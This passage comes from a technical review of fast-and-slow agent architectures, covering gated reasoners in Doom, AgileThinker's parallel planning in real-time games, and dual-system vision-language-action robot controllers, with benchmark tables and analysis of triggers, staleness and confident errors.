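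|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya, typed-decisions version | No gate | 77 | 5.3 | 0.7 | None |
| | Reasoner chooses | 83 | 8.0 | 1.3 | 26% |
| | Always explore | 83 | 9.7 | 2.7 | 77% |
| Laya, base version | No gate | 1 | 0 | 0 | None |
| | Reasoner chooses | 66 | 8.7 | 0.7 | 32% |
| | Always explore | 81 | 9.0 | 3.7 | 79% |

The base version of Laya, the best fast model offline, stood still for whole games when it played alone. It moved when either the reasoner or the fixed rule intervened. The fixed rule covered at least as much ground as the reasoner and opened more doors, so most of the benefit on those two measures came from interrupting the fast model and committing to a direction, and little came from the content of the reasoning.

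Agents with the reasoner died less often than those with the fixed rule, possibly because the reasoner made safer choices. But the fixed rule was in control for more than twice as many decisions as the reasoner, and Bailo points out that a plan keeps the agent moving into areas with enemies, so some of the extra deaths may come from longer exposure. The difference could also be due to chance, since there were only three games per version.

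The reasoner's advice was often out of date. In the versions with longer-lasting plans, when a plan took effect, the game image it was based on had a median age of 9 to 29 seconds. The fast model makes 18 to 58 decisions in that time. This problem doesn't arise in turn-based tests such as ALFWorld.

Some of the reasoning was also wrong. Bailo had told the reasoner that some doors need keys, which was true of another map. The game's description included whether a door was closed, but not whether it was locked. In the three versions that differed only in their triggers, closed doors stopped 25 plans. The reasoner concluded 17 times that it needed a key, and chose to open the door only once. Without the hint about keys, it never mentioned them and went back to collecting items.

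Nobody could have predicted these results from the offline scores, because the program that supplied the correct answers never chose to explore, the command that turned out to be most useful in live play.

### Uncertainty and lack of progress as triggers

Bailo's gate had five triggers. One was uncertainty, defined as low confidence on three decisions in a row. The others detected a lack of progress:

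- the agent had barely moved in 5 seconds, with no enemy in sight;
- it could not carry out three of its last six commands;
- it had given the same command in at least 80 per cent of its decisions over 15 seconds;
- it had reached no new part of the map in 15 seconds.

Language-model agents have used progress triggers since at least 2023, when Lin, Fu and colleagues published *SWIFTSAGE*. Their agent, SwiftSage, paired GPT-4 with a small model trained on examples of expert play. The small model chose each action until it had earned no reward for five steps, proposed an invalid action, was about to make a critical decision such as giving a final answer, or received an unexpected response from the environment. GPT-4 then identified the next subgoal and wrote a list of about five actions. The small model resumed control when the list ran out.

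SwiftSage scored 84.7 out of 100 on 30 types of simulated science tasks, while its small model alone scored 49.2. ReAct, an agent that called GPT-4 at every step, scored 36.4 and used 1,971 tokens per action, compared with 757 for SwiftSage. SwiftSage and ReAct also used different prompts, so the differences in their results can't be attributed to the gate alone.

An uncertainty trigger can stop a bad action before the agent takes it, but only if the fast model's confidence falls. A progress trigger does not depend on confidence, so it can catch cases where the fast model is confident but making no progress, though only after the failure. Waiting five steps without reward does little harm when an agent is searching a kitchen, but the trigger comes too late if the first of those steps destroys something the agent needs. Keramati and colleagues' simulated animal had the same delay when it resumed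 planning only after a run of unrewarded lever presses.

In Doom, the agent called the reasoner 7 times per game and visited 66 map cells with the uncertainty trigger alone, compared with 4 calls and 83 cells with the progress triggers. Each figure comes from three games, and Bailo doesn't conclude that either kind of trigger is better.

The distinction is also less clear in practice. In ReDAct's household games, the uncertainty gate called the large model mostly late in a game. The small model's uncertainty rose as a failing attempt went on, so it partly reflected a lack of progress.

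### When the fast model is confident and wrong

A confidence gate misses any mistake that the fast model makes with confidence above the gate's threshold. Suppose the fast model answers 100 questions and gets 20 wrong, 12 with a confidence below 0.6 and 8 with a confidence of 0.97. A gate set at 0.6 catches only the first 12, so the agent gets at most 92 right, even if the reasoning model is perfect. To catch the other 8, the designer has to raise the threshold above 0.97. The gate then also defers every right answer with a confidence of 0.97 or less, and the agent might end up reasoning about nearly every question.

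Yang and colleagues found a common situation that produces such mistakes. They gave Jev a log of people joining and leaving projects and asked which projects one person now belonged to. Jev made mistakes when several updates about that person were mixed in with other people's, but many of these mistakes could be detected from its low confidence (AUROC 0.83). They then added a one-line summary of the person's projects that omitted the latest update. When the outdated answer was among the options, Jev chose it over what the log showed in 61 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the number of updates and the length of the log.

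On these questions the AUROC fell to 0.53, close to chance, and for people with just two updates it was 0.26. In the two-update case, Jev was usually more confident when it followed the outdated summary than when it answered correctly, so a gate that deferred its least confident answers would mostly have deferred correct ones and done worse than random deferral.

This kind of mistake matters in practice because agents often work from summaries that they or other programs wrote earlier. In an agent with a fast and a slow process, the slow one may have written the summary, such as a plan or description. If the situation then changes, the fast model may follow the outdated summary confidently and never trigger an update.

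Letting the fast model decide when to defer doesn't solve the problem. Yang and colleagues added an option to pass the question to a stronger model. On the 738 real decisions, Jev used it for 1.6 per cent of questions and for only 3 of the 40 it got wrong. They also trained three open models to use this option. On the real decisions, one of them, Kev-4B, passed on 23 per cent of its errors before training and 47 per cent after. But the trained models passed on only 3 to 9 per cent of the errors caused by outdated summaries, because they had been trained to recognise questions that were hard for them, and these questions looked easy.

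Checking the summary against the log required step-by-step reasoning. When asked directly whether a summary was correct, Jev rejected 70 per cent of outdated ones in shorter logs, while Qwen3.8-27B rejected 95 per cent when it reasoned first. An agent could run such a check at fixed intervals or whenever a summary's source changes, regardless of how confident the fast model is. It could also send a small random sample of confident answers to the reasoner, which would show how often they are wrong but correct only those sampled. To catch most confident errors, the slow process has to run even when the fast one is confident, which is the main argument for keeping it running all the time.

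## AgileThinker: reacting and planning at the same time

A slow process that runs all the time can catch confident mistakes, but its answers still arrive late. Traffic, kitchens and video games keep changing while an agent thinks, so a well-reasoned action may fit a situation that has already passed. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) addresses this delay with AgileThinker, an agent whose fast model can read the slow model's unfinished reasoning.

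### A clock that counts tokens

Wen and colleagues built a test environment, Real-Time Reasoning Gym, with three games. In Freeway, the agent crosses lanes of traffic. In Snake, it steers a growing snake towards food that soon disappears, avoiding walls, obstacles and the snake's own body. In Overcooked, it makes and serves soup with a scripted partner. Scores run from 0 to 1.

The games advance at a fixed rate whether or not the agent has chosen an action. The clock counts the tokens the agent generates instead of seconds, so the results don't depend on the hardware. Suppose Snake advances every 8,000 tokens and a reasoning model needs 20,000 tokens to pick a move. The snake keeps going in its current direction at 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, so it is two cells away from where the model saw it when the model's move takes effect at 24,000.

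Tokens are a good substitute for time because language models generate them at a steady rate. Wen and colleagues measured about 0.047 seconds per token on DeepSeek's own servers, so 8,000 tokens take roughly six minutes. Even the fastest setting, 4,000 tokens per step, gives the agent about three minutes per move, which is very slow for a video game.

### One step of AgileThinker

AgileThinker runs two language models at once. The planning thread uses DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and the reactive thread uses DeepSeek-V3, which answers without long reasoning. Suppose each step of Snake lasts 8,000 tokens, the reactive thread gets the last 2,000, and the planner has been working since the start of step 1. Step 3 then goes as follows:

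1. The planning thread carries on reasoning about the position it saw at step 1.
2. After 6,000 tokens, the reactive thread receives the current position and everything the planner has written so far, about 22,000 tokens.
3. The reactive thread chooses a move within its 2,000 tokens, while the planner keeps writing.
4. At 8,000 tokens, the game carries out the reactive thread's move and step 4 begins. The planner looks at a new position only after finishing its current plan.

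Wen and colleagues describe a game in which this made a difference. At step 3, DeepSeek-V3 on its own chose the nearest food, which left the snake trapped and certain to crash three steps later. DeepSeek-R1 on its own was still reasoning about step 1, so the snake continued left by default and later hit a wall following the outdated plan. But R1's unfinished reasoning had already established that eating the nearest food would lead to a collision, and that this food would last long enough to be eaten later. AgileThinker's reactive thread read this and moved the snake up, towards safer food.

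In AgileThinker, the slow planning thread informs the fast reactive thread, which makes the final choice of move. The two threads run in parallel, but this is not parallel-competitive control, because the planner never submits a move for an arbiter to compare with the reactive thread's. It is not default-interventionist control either, because no gate calls the planner and the planner can't override a move. AlphaGo Zero reverses the roles, with a fast network guiding a slow search that picks the move.

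AgileThinker therefore always has a move ready in time, but a good plan helps only if the reactive model interprets it correctly and identifies which parts still apply. Jev, the fast decision model, often relied on an outdated summary rather than the log in its input. AgileThinker's prompt reduces this risk by giving the turn when the planner's reasoning began and calling it a "strategic reference, not a mandatory instruction".

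### Results under difficulty and time pressure

Wen and colleagues ran each agent 32 times per setting, with four runs on each of eight versions of each game. At 8,000 tokens per step, the reactive agent's average score fell from 0.89 on easy games to 0.15 on hard ones, while AgileThinker's fell from 0.88 to 0.50. The planner therefore did not improve the average score on easy games.

The next table shows average scores at medium difficulty as the games speed up.

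| Tokens per step | Reactive agent | Planning agent | AgileThinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 16,000 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 8,000 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The planning agent does best when it has plenty of time. On Snake at 32,000 tokens per step, it scored 0.96 and AgileThinker scored 0.83, so letting the fast model make the final decision can spoil a good plan. The reactive agent also beat AgileThinker on easy Snake, 0.77 to 0.69.

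AgileThinker's advantage can also disappear under extreme time pressure. Wen and colleagues also tested a version built on a newer model, DeepSeek-V3.2, on hard games. At 8,000 tokens per step, its average score was 0.55, compared with 0.42 for the reactive agent. At 4,000, its average was 0.39, slightly worse than reacting alone. The planner may have had too little time to produce a useful plan before the position changed.

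The original version kept its lead when Wen and colleagues replaced the token clock with real time, allowing six minutes per step:

| Agent | Freeway | Snake | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive agent | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Planning agent | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| AgileThinker | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.89 |

The results also depend on how many of each step's 8,000 tokens the reactive thread gets. With only 500, AgileThinker scored poorly because the thread couldn't process the planner's reasoning and choose a move in time. The best allowance was about 5,000 tokens in Freeway and 2,000 in the other two games, close to the length of the longest answers the reactive model naturally wrote. With a larger allowance, the reactive thread starts earlier, gets less of the planner's reasoning and then sits idle. AgileThinker still beat the single agents over a wide range of allowances, so a designer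 needs only a rough estimate of the best one.

### Whether extra computation explains the gain

In the main experiments, AgileThinker's two threads each generated tokens at full speed, so it could do more computation per step than either single agent. To check whether this explained its lead, Wen and colleagues made the threads take turns, so that together they generated no more tokens than one would alone. The scores below are for medium difficulty at 8,000 tokens per step.

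| Game | Reactive agent | Planning agent | AgileThinker, taking turns | AgileThinker, in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Snake | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Overcooked | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.85 | 0.92 |

AgileThinker kept most of its advantage. The reactive agent probably used less than its full allowance, since DeepSeek-V3 stops when it has an answer, but more tokens would not necessarily have helped a single agent. When Wen and colleagues cut off DeepSeek-R1's reasoning at 4,000 tokens so that it would choose a move at every step, it averaged 0.01, mostly because it failed to produce a move. A second model could make good use of unfinished reasoning, even though it was nearly useless to R1 alone. The comparison isn't exact, because AgileThinker's planner can continue the same reasoning over several steps.

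Wen and colleagues also tested AgileThinker with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google doesn't publish that model's reasoning, so the reactive agent could read only the planner's finished output. On medium Freeway at 8,000 tokens per step, this version scored 0.31, compared with 0.12 for reacting alone and 0.25 for planning alone. The DeepSeek version, whose reactive agent could read the planner's unfinished reasoning, scored 0.85 in the same setting, compared with 0.29 for reacting alone. The larger gain suggests that early access to the reasoning helps, but the models also differ.

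Wen and colleagues did not compare AgileThinker with a gated planner. The single agents in their tests either reacted at every step, planned at length or wrote a program to play the game. The results show that combining the two processes beats using either alone under pressure, but not that the planner has to run continuously. A gate that called the planner only in difficult positions might have scored as well with far fewer tokens, especially on easy games. It might also have called the planner too late, since planning that takes three steps has to start three steps before the agent needs the plan.

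### Talker-Reasoner and DPT-Agent

Two earlier agents also ran a slow process in the background, but their fast processes used only the finished results of the slow one. One was Talker-Reasoner, a sleep coach described in *Agents Thinking Fast and Slow* (Christakopoulou, Mourad and Matarić, 2024). Its Talker chatted with the user, and its Reasoner made plans, searched for resources such as videos, and kept a record of the user's problems, goals and stage of coaching. The Talker read the latest saved version of this record and could reply before the Reasoner had updated it.

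This suited the early part of a conversation, when the Talker was mostly asking questions. Once the record showed that coaching had reached the planning stage, the Talker waited for the Reasoner. Because the Talker waits before producing an answer, this is closer to pre-emptive choice than to an override, although Christakopoulou and colleagues describe it as the slow system overruling the fast one's impulses.

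The rule for waiting can fail because it depends on the same delayed record. In one conversation, a user asked for a plan to deal with noise and light in the bedroom. The record still showed the earlier stage, so the Talker immediately wrote a generic plan itself. It waited for the Reasoner's plan and passed it on only after the user asked for a step-by-step version with resources. Christakopoulou and colleagues reported examples like this but no measurements, so it isn't clear how often the Talker answered too soon.

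*Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DPT-Agent, which uses a finite-state machine instead of a language model as its fast process. This program moves between a fixed set of states according to rules. In a burger-making version of Overcooked that advances every quarter of a second, it chooses tasks such as preparing an ingredient or serving an order. Meanwhile, a language model infers what the agent's partner is trying to do, reviews the game so far and writes guidelines. Another call to the model turns the guidelines into code that changes the program's rules. The program keeps acting throughout, and the slow process affects its later decisions through these rule changes, without choosing individual actions.

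With scripted partners, DPT-Agent averaged 46.6 points across a range of language models, while two established designs, ReAct and Reflexion, averaged 11.8 and 15.5 with the same models. The gap was largest for models that reason slowly. With OpenAI's o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting, DPT-Agent scored 55 and ReAct scored −43, because missed orders lose points. Inferring the partner's intentions contributed little, since DPT-Agent averaged 44.2 without it.

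Zhang and colleagues then tested the agents with university students, this time giving ReAct and Reflexion a finite-state machine too. On one kitchen layout, DPT-Agent scored 112 and ReAct scored 99, a difference of about one standard error if the scores are treated as independent. On the other layout, DPT-Agent scored 161 and the better of the other two agents scored 120. Background reflection therefore helped in at least one kitchen even when every agent had a fast process. But the finite-state machine also performs well by itself, and they acknowledge that DPT-Agent doesn't beat it consistently across language models.

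Bailo notes that the slow part runs continuously in both AgileThinker and DPT-Agent, unlike in the Doom agent, whose gated reasoner often supplied outdated plans.

### When the slow model's guidance helps

Slow reasoning helps a fast process only if it improves on quick reactions. Li and Shi (2026) tested this in *The Latent Bridge* with a fast model that acts about 15 times a second and a slow one that produces new guidance about once a second. The fast model received the guidance either as text or through a learned channel, in which a small network converted the slow model's internal activity into eight vectors that the fast model processed like tokens.

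On the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, the fast model scored 273 alone, 401 with text and 628 with the learned channel. On River Raid, a shooting game, it scored 994 alone, 639 with text and 566 with the learned channel. Across seven games and a driving simulator, the gain from the learned channel correlated at 0.93 with the gain from text. Much of this correlation is to be expected, because Li and Shi trained the channel to reproduce the effect of the text. The correlation still supports their advice to try text first and drop the slow model if text doesn't help. In the driving simulator, neither form of guidance improved on the fast model alone, even on routes that required planning.

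The content of the guidance accounted for only part of the benefit. On Ms. Pac-Man, the fast model scored 666 with the eight real vectors and 408 when zeros replaced them, which was still well above its score with no vectors. Li and Shi attribute this remaining gain to the extra positions, which give the fast model more room to compute.

More guidance could also hurt performance. When Li and Shi gave the fast model the last three pieces of text instead of only the latest, its score fell to zero in every game of Road Runner, where obstacles appear suddenly. They suggest that the model couldn't tell which pieces were out of date. Stating when the planner's reasoning began, as AgileThinker does, may therefore matter a good deal.

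*LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) gives the fast process even more direct access to the slow process's unfinished reasoning. Its system, AsyncLLM, runs several copies of one model that share memory, so the fast process can use the latest reasoning without rereading it as text. In two Doom scenarios, the agent reacted much sooner than a version that reasoned before each action, while keeping the benefit of reasoning.

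AsyncLLM also monitored computer logs for faults such as memory leaks. It identified the fault in 19 of 34 cases, compared with 21 for an agent that read the whole log before answering. On average, it answered after seeing 55 per cent of the log and took 3,837 processing steps instead of 8,452. But about two copies of the model were active at once, so it probably used only slightly less computation in total.

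### Training one model to watch the clock

AgileThinker gives its reactive thread the same share of every step, whether the position needs an immediate move or much longer thought. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent should learn how long to think in each situation. They trained a single 4-billion-parameter model on versions of Snake and the road-crossing game Frogger that kept running while the model reasoned. The model received new positions as it reasoned, so it could revise its decision before acting. The games started at 1,600 tokens per step and gradually sped up over training.

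As the time allowed per step fell from 400 tokens to 50, the trained model's reward on familiar tasks fell by 18 per cent and AgileThinker's by 60 per cent. On tasks that neither had practised, the trained model averaged 83 per cent of the available reward and AgileThinker 18 per cent. At 50 tokens per step, the trained model won 69 per cent of games on the unfamiliar Frogger task. It lost 19 per cent of games because it failed to act in time and 12 per cent because it chose a bad move.

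This isn't a fair test of one process against two, because Schneider and colleagues built their version of AgileThinker from a model trained only on games that paused while it thought. Training a single model on games that kept moving raised its score on familiar Snake tasks at 50 tokens per step from 0.02 to 0.55, before they added the other techniques. An AgileThinker trained in the same way might have done much better. The result does show that one model can balance speed and thought well, at least in simple games.

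### Moving the slow work out of the game

Time pressure remains a serious problem for the strongest models. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 50 games and web tasks, such as winning a live auction. With high reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 completed 70 per cent of the tasks when the clock stopped while it thought, but 14 per cent in real time. When time was measured by the tokens a model generated, with 64 tokens counting as one second, it completed 30 per cent with high effort and 44 per cent with low effort. On the same clock, more effort raised Kimi-K3's score from 24 to 36 per cent, so shorter reasoning isn't always better.

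A capable slow model can sometimes write its own fast process. Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Gym-Anything-RT*, tested GPT-6 Astra on 100 small games. It passed 75 per cent when the games paused for it and 9 per cent when they ran in real time. Letting it write and run code raised its real-time pass rate to 31 per cent. For a game that required clicking moving keys, it wrote a script that found each key on the screen and clicked it within 200 milliseconds.

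Code works best when simple rules can describe good play. In Wen and colleagues' tests, programs written by DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.70 on medium Freeway, where a standard search can find a safe route. They scored only 0.18 on medium Snake, where they looked just a few moves ahead.

The slow model can also do its work between games. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared Jev with GPT-6.1-sol, which took about 19 seconds per response. GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of six types of game when the games paused for it, but in real time it averaged 1.5 out of 100, while Jev averaged 13.5. Pan and colleagues then had GPT-6.1-sol study Jev's failures, try out corrections in paused games and write instructions for Jev to follow. They kept only new instructions that raised Jev's score on a separate set of practice games.

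After two rounds, Jev averaged 24.2 on test games not used to write or choose the instructions, with no help from the slow model during play. This is still far from good play, but the agent no longer has to wait for the slow model or run it at every step. However, the instructions stay fixed during a game, so unlike AgileThinker's planner, the slow model can't help with situations they don't cover.

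## Robots that run a slow vision-language model and a fast motor policy

A robot's surroundings keep changing while it computes, and it has to act much more often than a game-playing agent. Many robots now use a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Most of a VLA is usually a vision-language model (VLM), a language model that also reads images. Training on web data lets the VLM recognise a ketchup bottle and interpret "put it away", but its size makes it slow. *OpenHelix* (Cui, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports that RT-2, an early VLA, ran at 1 to 3 Hz (updates per second) with 55 billion parameters and at about 5 Hz with 5 billion. Small policies ran at around 50 Hz.

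A robot hand moving at half a metre per second travels 25 cm between updates at 2 Hz, but only 2.5 mm at 200 Hz. Designers can reduce the effect of slow updates by having the model output a short sequence of future movements, called a chunk, which the robot carries out while the model computes the next one. But the later movements in a chunk are based on an old image of the scene. Dual-system VLAs therefore add a smaller policy that turns the VLM's latest output into motor commands at a higher rate.

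### GR00T N1 and Helix

NVIDIA and the robot maker Figure both introduced dual-system VLAs for humanoid robots in 2025. The table draws on NVIDIA's paper, *GR00T N1* (2025), and Figure's company write-up, *Helix*.

| | GR00T N1 | Helix |
|---|---|---|
| Slow part | VLM with 1.34 billion parameters, 10 Hz | VLM with 7 billion parameters, 7–9 Hz |
| Fast part | Action module, 120 Hz | Policy with 80 million parameters, 200 Hz |
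| What the slow part sends | Features for each piece of image and text | One vector |
| How images reach the fast part | Only through the VLM | Directly from the camera, and through the VLM |

GR00T N1's action module receives the vision-language model's features and the robot's joint positions. It starts with a chunk of 16 random movements and refines them in four steps. For example, if a movement starts at −2 cm and should be 4 cm, an ideal module would add 1.5 cm, a quarter of the difference, at each step. Computing a chunk takes 63.9 ms, and executing it at 120 Hz takes 133 ms.

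NVIDIA trained the two parts together by mixing recorded movements with noise and training the network to predict the direction back to the recording. It kept the language part of the VLM fixed and trained the rest. Figure trained Helix on about 500 hours of demonstrations by human operators. It used errors in the fast policy's movements to adjust the VLM too, through the vector that connects them, so the VLM learned to send information that made the movements more accurate. Figure also offset the two parts' inputs in time during training to match the delay on the real robot.

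### One grasp, from instruction to movement

Suppose Helix has to pick up a ketchup bottle, and its VLM takes 125 ms per update:

1. At 0 ms, the VLM receives a camera image and the instruction.
2. At 125 ms, it stores a new vector in shared memory and starts on the latest image. The fast policy combines this vector with its own camera input and issues a command every 5 ms.
3. At 150 ms, someone knocks the bottle 3 cm to the left. The fast policy's next image shows the new position, and it redirects the hand. The vector still represents picking up the ketchup.
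4. At 250 ms, a second vector arrives, based on the image from 125 ms, before the bottle moved.
5. At 375 ms, the first vector based on the bottle's new position arrives. The fast policy has issued about 45 commands since the knock.

If the user had asked for the mustard instead at 150 ms, the hand would have kept reaching for the ketchup until 375 ms, because the fast policy receives instructions only through the vector.

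GR00T N1's action module can't correct for a moved bottle until the vision-language model (VLM) has processed a new image. The VLM runs at 10 Hz, so a bottle rolling at 20 cm per second moves 2 cm between updates. Cui and colleagues don't count GR00T N1 as a dual-system vision-language-action model, because its action module has no camera input of its own.

### Why the System 1 and System 2 labels mislead

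Both companies call the VLM System 2 and the fast part System 1. But Helix's fast policy has no independent answer for the VLM to override. Without the VLM's vector, it has no instruction and can't choose between ketchup and mustard. The VLM issues no motor commands, so an arbiter would have nothing to compare. The slow part runs continuously and sets the goal, and the fast part determines the movement, much as in AgileThinker. Unlike Helix's policy, AgileThinker's reactive model can play without its planner.

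The VLM doesn't deliberate in the usual sense either. In GR00T N1, it processes its input once, and the action module uses features from only the VLM's 12th layer. The action module is supposedly the intuitive part, but it works in repeated steps.

Hierarchical control is a better description of these robots, because each layer sets targets for a faster layer below it. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a third layer, System 0, a 10-million-parameter network that handles balance and contact at 1,000 Hz. System 0 has no obvious counterpart in dual-process psychology. Figure's main evidence is a four-minute demonstration of a robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher, which doesn't show how often the robot succeeds.

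### Whether the fast policy uses the slow signal

Cui and colleagues removed or delayed the slow model in tests on CALVIN, a simulated robot benchmark. The robot receives five instructions in a row, and its score is the average number it completes before failing. Their fast policy normally has its own text encoder, so it can follow instructions without the slow model.

| System | Standard instructions | More varied wording |
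|---|---|---|
| Fast policy alone | 3.27 | 1.42 |
| With VLM | 3.30 | 1.72 |
| With VLM and extra training, VLM called every 10 steps | 3.45 | 2.26 |
| With VLM and extra training, VLM called every 60 steps | 3.44 | 2.20 |

The vision-language model helped mainly with unfamiliar wording. Calling it every 60 steps, which amounted to once per task, barely lowered the score. Performance was also similar across calling rates when the objects moved.

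To find out why, Cui and colleagues compared the vector with the representations of individual words while a block slid to the left. The closest words described the object and action in the instruction, and they hardly changed as the block moved. The vector encoded the instruction but little about the current scene, so it didn't go out of date.

The extra training in the last two rows required the VLM's vector to predict the robot's movements, which should make the vector contain more visual information. This raised the score from 3.45 to 4.01 in a trial on 100 sequences, but the gain was much smaller in the full test of 1,000. A single VLM call was still enough.

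Removing images from the VLM's input lowered the score from 3.45 to 1.77 in the smaller trial. Cui and colleagues take this as evidence that the VLM contributes more than text processing. But the fast policy scored 3.27 without any VLM in the full test, so the text-only VLM's output probably also disrupted the policy.

In *When to Ask for Help*, Zhang (2026) tested delayed and incorrect signals from the slow model in FiS-VLA, whose fast part reuses the slow model's last layers. On recorded demonstrations, signals up to eight steps old did not increase the error in the predicted movements, while signals from a different task increased the error by 11 per cent. The fast part therefore used the signal, and the signal stayed useful for at least eight steps. Calling the slow model every eighth step instead of every step cut the average time per step from 108 to 51 ms.

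Recorded demonstrations are an easy test because the robot's mistakes can't affect what happens next. When Zhang let the retrained model control a simulated robot, it failed every attempt at both calling rates tested, so the experiment couldn't show whether an old signal affects success.

### Fresh images matter more than fresh context

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Asynchronous System for Humanoids (DASH)*, tested a robot whose fast part has its own image encoder. Their simulator kept running while the model computed, whereas simulators normally pause. They compared DASH with a synchronous version, in which every new chunk of actions had to wait for the VLM. DASH updated at 20 Hz regardless of the size of its VLM.

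| VLM parameters | Synchronous rate | Synchronous success | DASH without delay training | DASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 9.7 Hz | 64.5% | 61.8% | 65.5% |
| 2 billion | 7.6 Hz | 66.4% | 65.5% | 69.1% |
| 4 billion | 5.5 Hz | 63.6% | 62.3% | 69.5% |
| 8 billion | 4.1 Hz | 62.7% | 62.7% | 65.9% |

Running the VLM and the motor policy asynchronously didn't help until Wang and colleagues trained the motor policy on VLM signals of varying ages. Even then, the average gain over the synchronous version was about 3 percentage points. Each success rate comes from 250 attempts and has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the synchronous version may be nearly as good on these tasks, where few things move on their own.

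The image encoder made a larger difference. With a fixed 4-billion-parameter VLM, the success rate was 55.0 per cent without the encoder and 69.5 per cent with it. Some of this gain may come from training the encoder on the robot's tasks, since the VLM's image processing stayed fixed. Retraining the whole VLM without the encoder reached only 62.6 per cent, which suggests that fresh images also helped.

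On a real humanoid, DASH succeeded in 23 of 24 attempts and the synchronous version in 16. The two versions also joined successive chunks differently, and Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to this difference.

*Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* (2026) added a fast action module to an existing driving model and tested it at both 10 Hz and 20 Hz, which separates the effect of the module from the effect of its update rate. The module itself accounted for the higher driving score. Running it at 20 Hz instead of 10 Hz let the car complete more of its routes, with a third fewer red-light violations.

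Other designs are meant to keep the slow signal from going out of date. The planner in *Libra-VLA* (2026) sends a sequence of rough movements, one for each coming time step. *Latent Bridge* (2026), a robotics paper with nearly the same title as Li and Shi's work on games, uses a small network to predict how the VLM's features have changed since its last call. On GR00T N1.6, the VLM takes 63 ms, the action module 27 ms and the predictor 2 ms. Replacing every second VLM call with the predictor would therefore cut the average total time from 90 to about 60 ms.

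### Calling the slow model when something goes wrong

Some robots have a fast policy that can complete a task alone and a slow model that intervenes. In *FailSafe* (2025), a VLM checks the robot every 10 steps. If it detects a failure, it issues recovery movements, then returns control to the fast policy. This is close to default-interventionist control, except that the VLM also performs the checks, so it has to run even when nothing is wrong. *Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) trained a VLM to verify both plans and their execution, and it raised success rates in simulation and on real robots.

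A monitor that uses less compute than the VLM can control when the VLM is called. In *ProAct-VLM* (2026), a program monitors the plan and triggers replanning when a new object appears, before the robot has failed. The TUD system, which Zhang describes, calls its slow model when the fast policy's successive predictions differ too much. This cut calls to the slow model by 75 per cent on a real robot.

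A good trigger is not enough if the slow model's help is poor. Zhang used OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter VLA, as the fast policy and paired it with a VLM that could replace OpenVLA's instruction with a new subgoal. The stall trigger called the VLM when the robot's hand had moved less than 2 cm in 15 steps. The table shows results from 90 attempts per version on LIBERO-Spatial, a set of simulated tasks.

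| When and how the VLM intervened | Successes |
|---|---|
| Never | 52 |
| New instruction every 25 steps | 39 |
| New instruction after a stall | 43 |
| New instruction after a stall, withdrawn after the next stall | 54 |
| Choice among three of the fast policy's movements after a stall | 56 |
| The same choice, with the movements in random order | 57 |

The stall trigger concentrated calls to the slow model on the hardest tasks, but the new instructions often disrupted the fast policy. The policy completed one task 8 times in 10 by itself but only 4 times in 10 with stall-triggered instructions. On a second set of tasks, giving the policy new instructions every 25 steps cut its successes from 48 to 6 in 100. Withdrawing unhelpful instructions only restored the original 48.

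Letting the VLM choose among possible movements did no harm, but its choices weren't informative. It picked the third option 524 times out of 573. Shuffling the options made its choices effectively random, and the success rate stayed the same.

Zhang also calculated when a fixed schedule is good enough. Suppose a failure starts with probability π at each step and lasts until the next slow call. With calls every k steps, it lasts k/2 steps on average. If a call costs c and each failing step costs w, the average cost per step is

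c/k + wπk/2

The average penalty per step from calls and failures is lowest when the robot calls the slow model every k = √(2c/(wπ)) steps, where c is the penalty for a call, w is the penalty for a failing step, and π is the chance that a failure starts on a given step. If w is half of c and π is 1 per cent, the robot should call the slow model every 20 steps. A trigger can improve on this schedule only if it uses some information about when failures happen. In Zhang's simulation, a trigger raised success by 0.5 percentage points over a fixed schedule when failures were spread evenly and by 5.9 points when they were concentrated in certain steps.

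The warning also has to come early enough for the slow model to respond before the failure. *LM-X* (2026) trained a VLA to predict its own uncertainty, and these predictions gave 1.54 seconds' warning of failures at a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent. That would have been enough time for Zhang's VLM to write a one-sentence subgoal, which took 0.46 seconds, but not to describe the scene and then plan, which took 2.15 seconds.

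### Newer systems and single models

*HWAM* (2026) reports that GR00T N1.5 and N1.7, later versions of GR00T N1, improved instruction following and adopted a newer VLM. GR00T 2, which NVIDIA announced in November 2026, uses one network to predict both the robot's movements and the camera images that should follow. Its faster version takes about 124 ms per prediction. For complex tasks, a separate reasoning model plans and checks its work. According to 易 (2026), in *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？*, this combination assembled each of three toys in 97 or 98 of 100 attempts. These results don't show how much the reasoning model contributed.

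General-purpose models can also control robots without a separate motor policy. 易 reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 74.8 per cent on the RoboLab-120 benchmark but took 18.56 seconds per inference. That might be fast enough to sort objects on a table, but it is far too slow to catch a rolling bottle.

Other designs use one model for both the slow and fast processes. OneTwoVLA, which Zhang also describes, learns when to switch between reasoning and acting. *UniFS* (2026) argues for a unified model because, with separate modules, it is hard to choose how often the VLM should update. If it updates too rarely, its context goes out of date, and if it updates too often, the robot loses the speed advantage.

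Faster hardware may reduce the need to pair a slow vision-language model (VLM) with a separate fast motor policy. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026) describes a setup in which the VLM could run at 301 Hz, fast enough to keep up with the motors without a separate policy. Lowering its rate to 10 Hz still frees computing power for the action module.

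## Speculative decoding: a small model drafts and a large model checks

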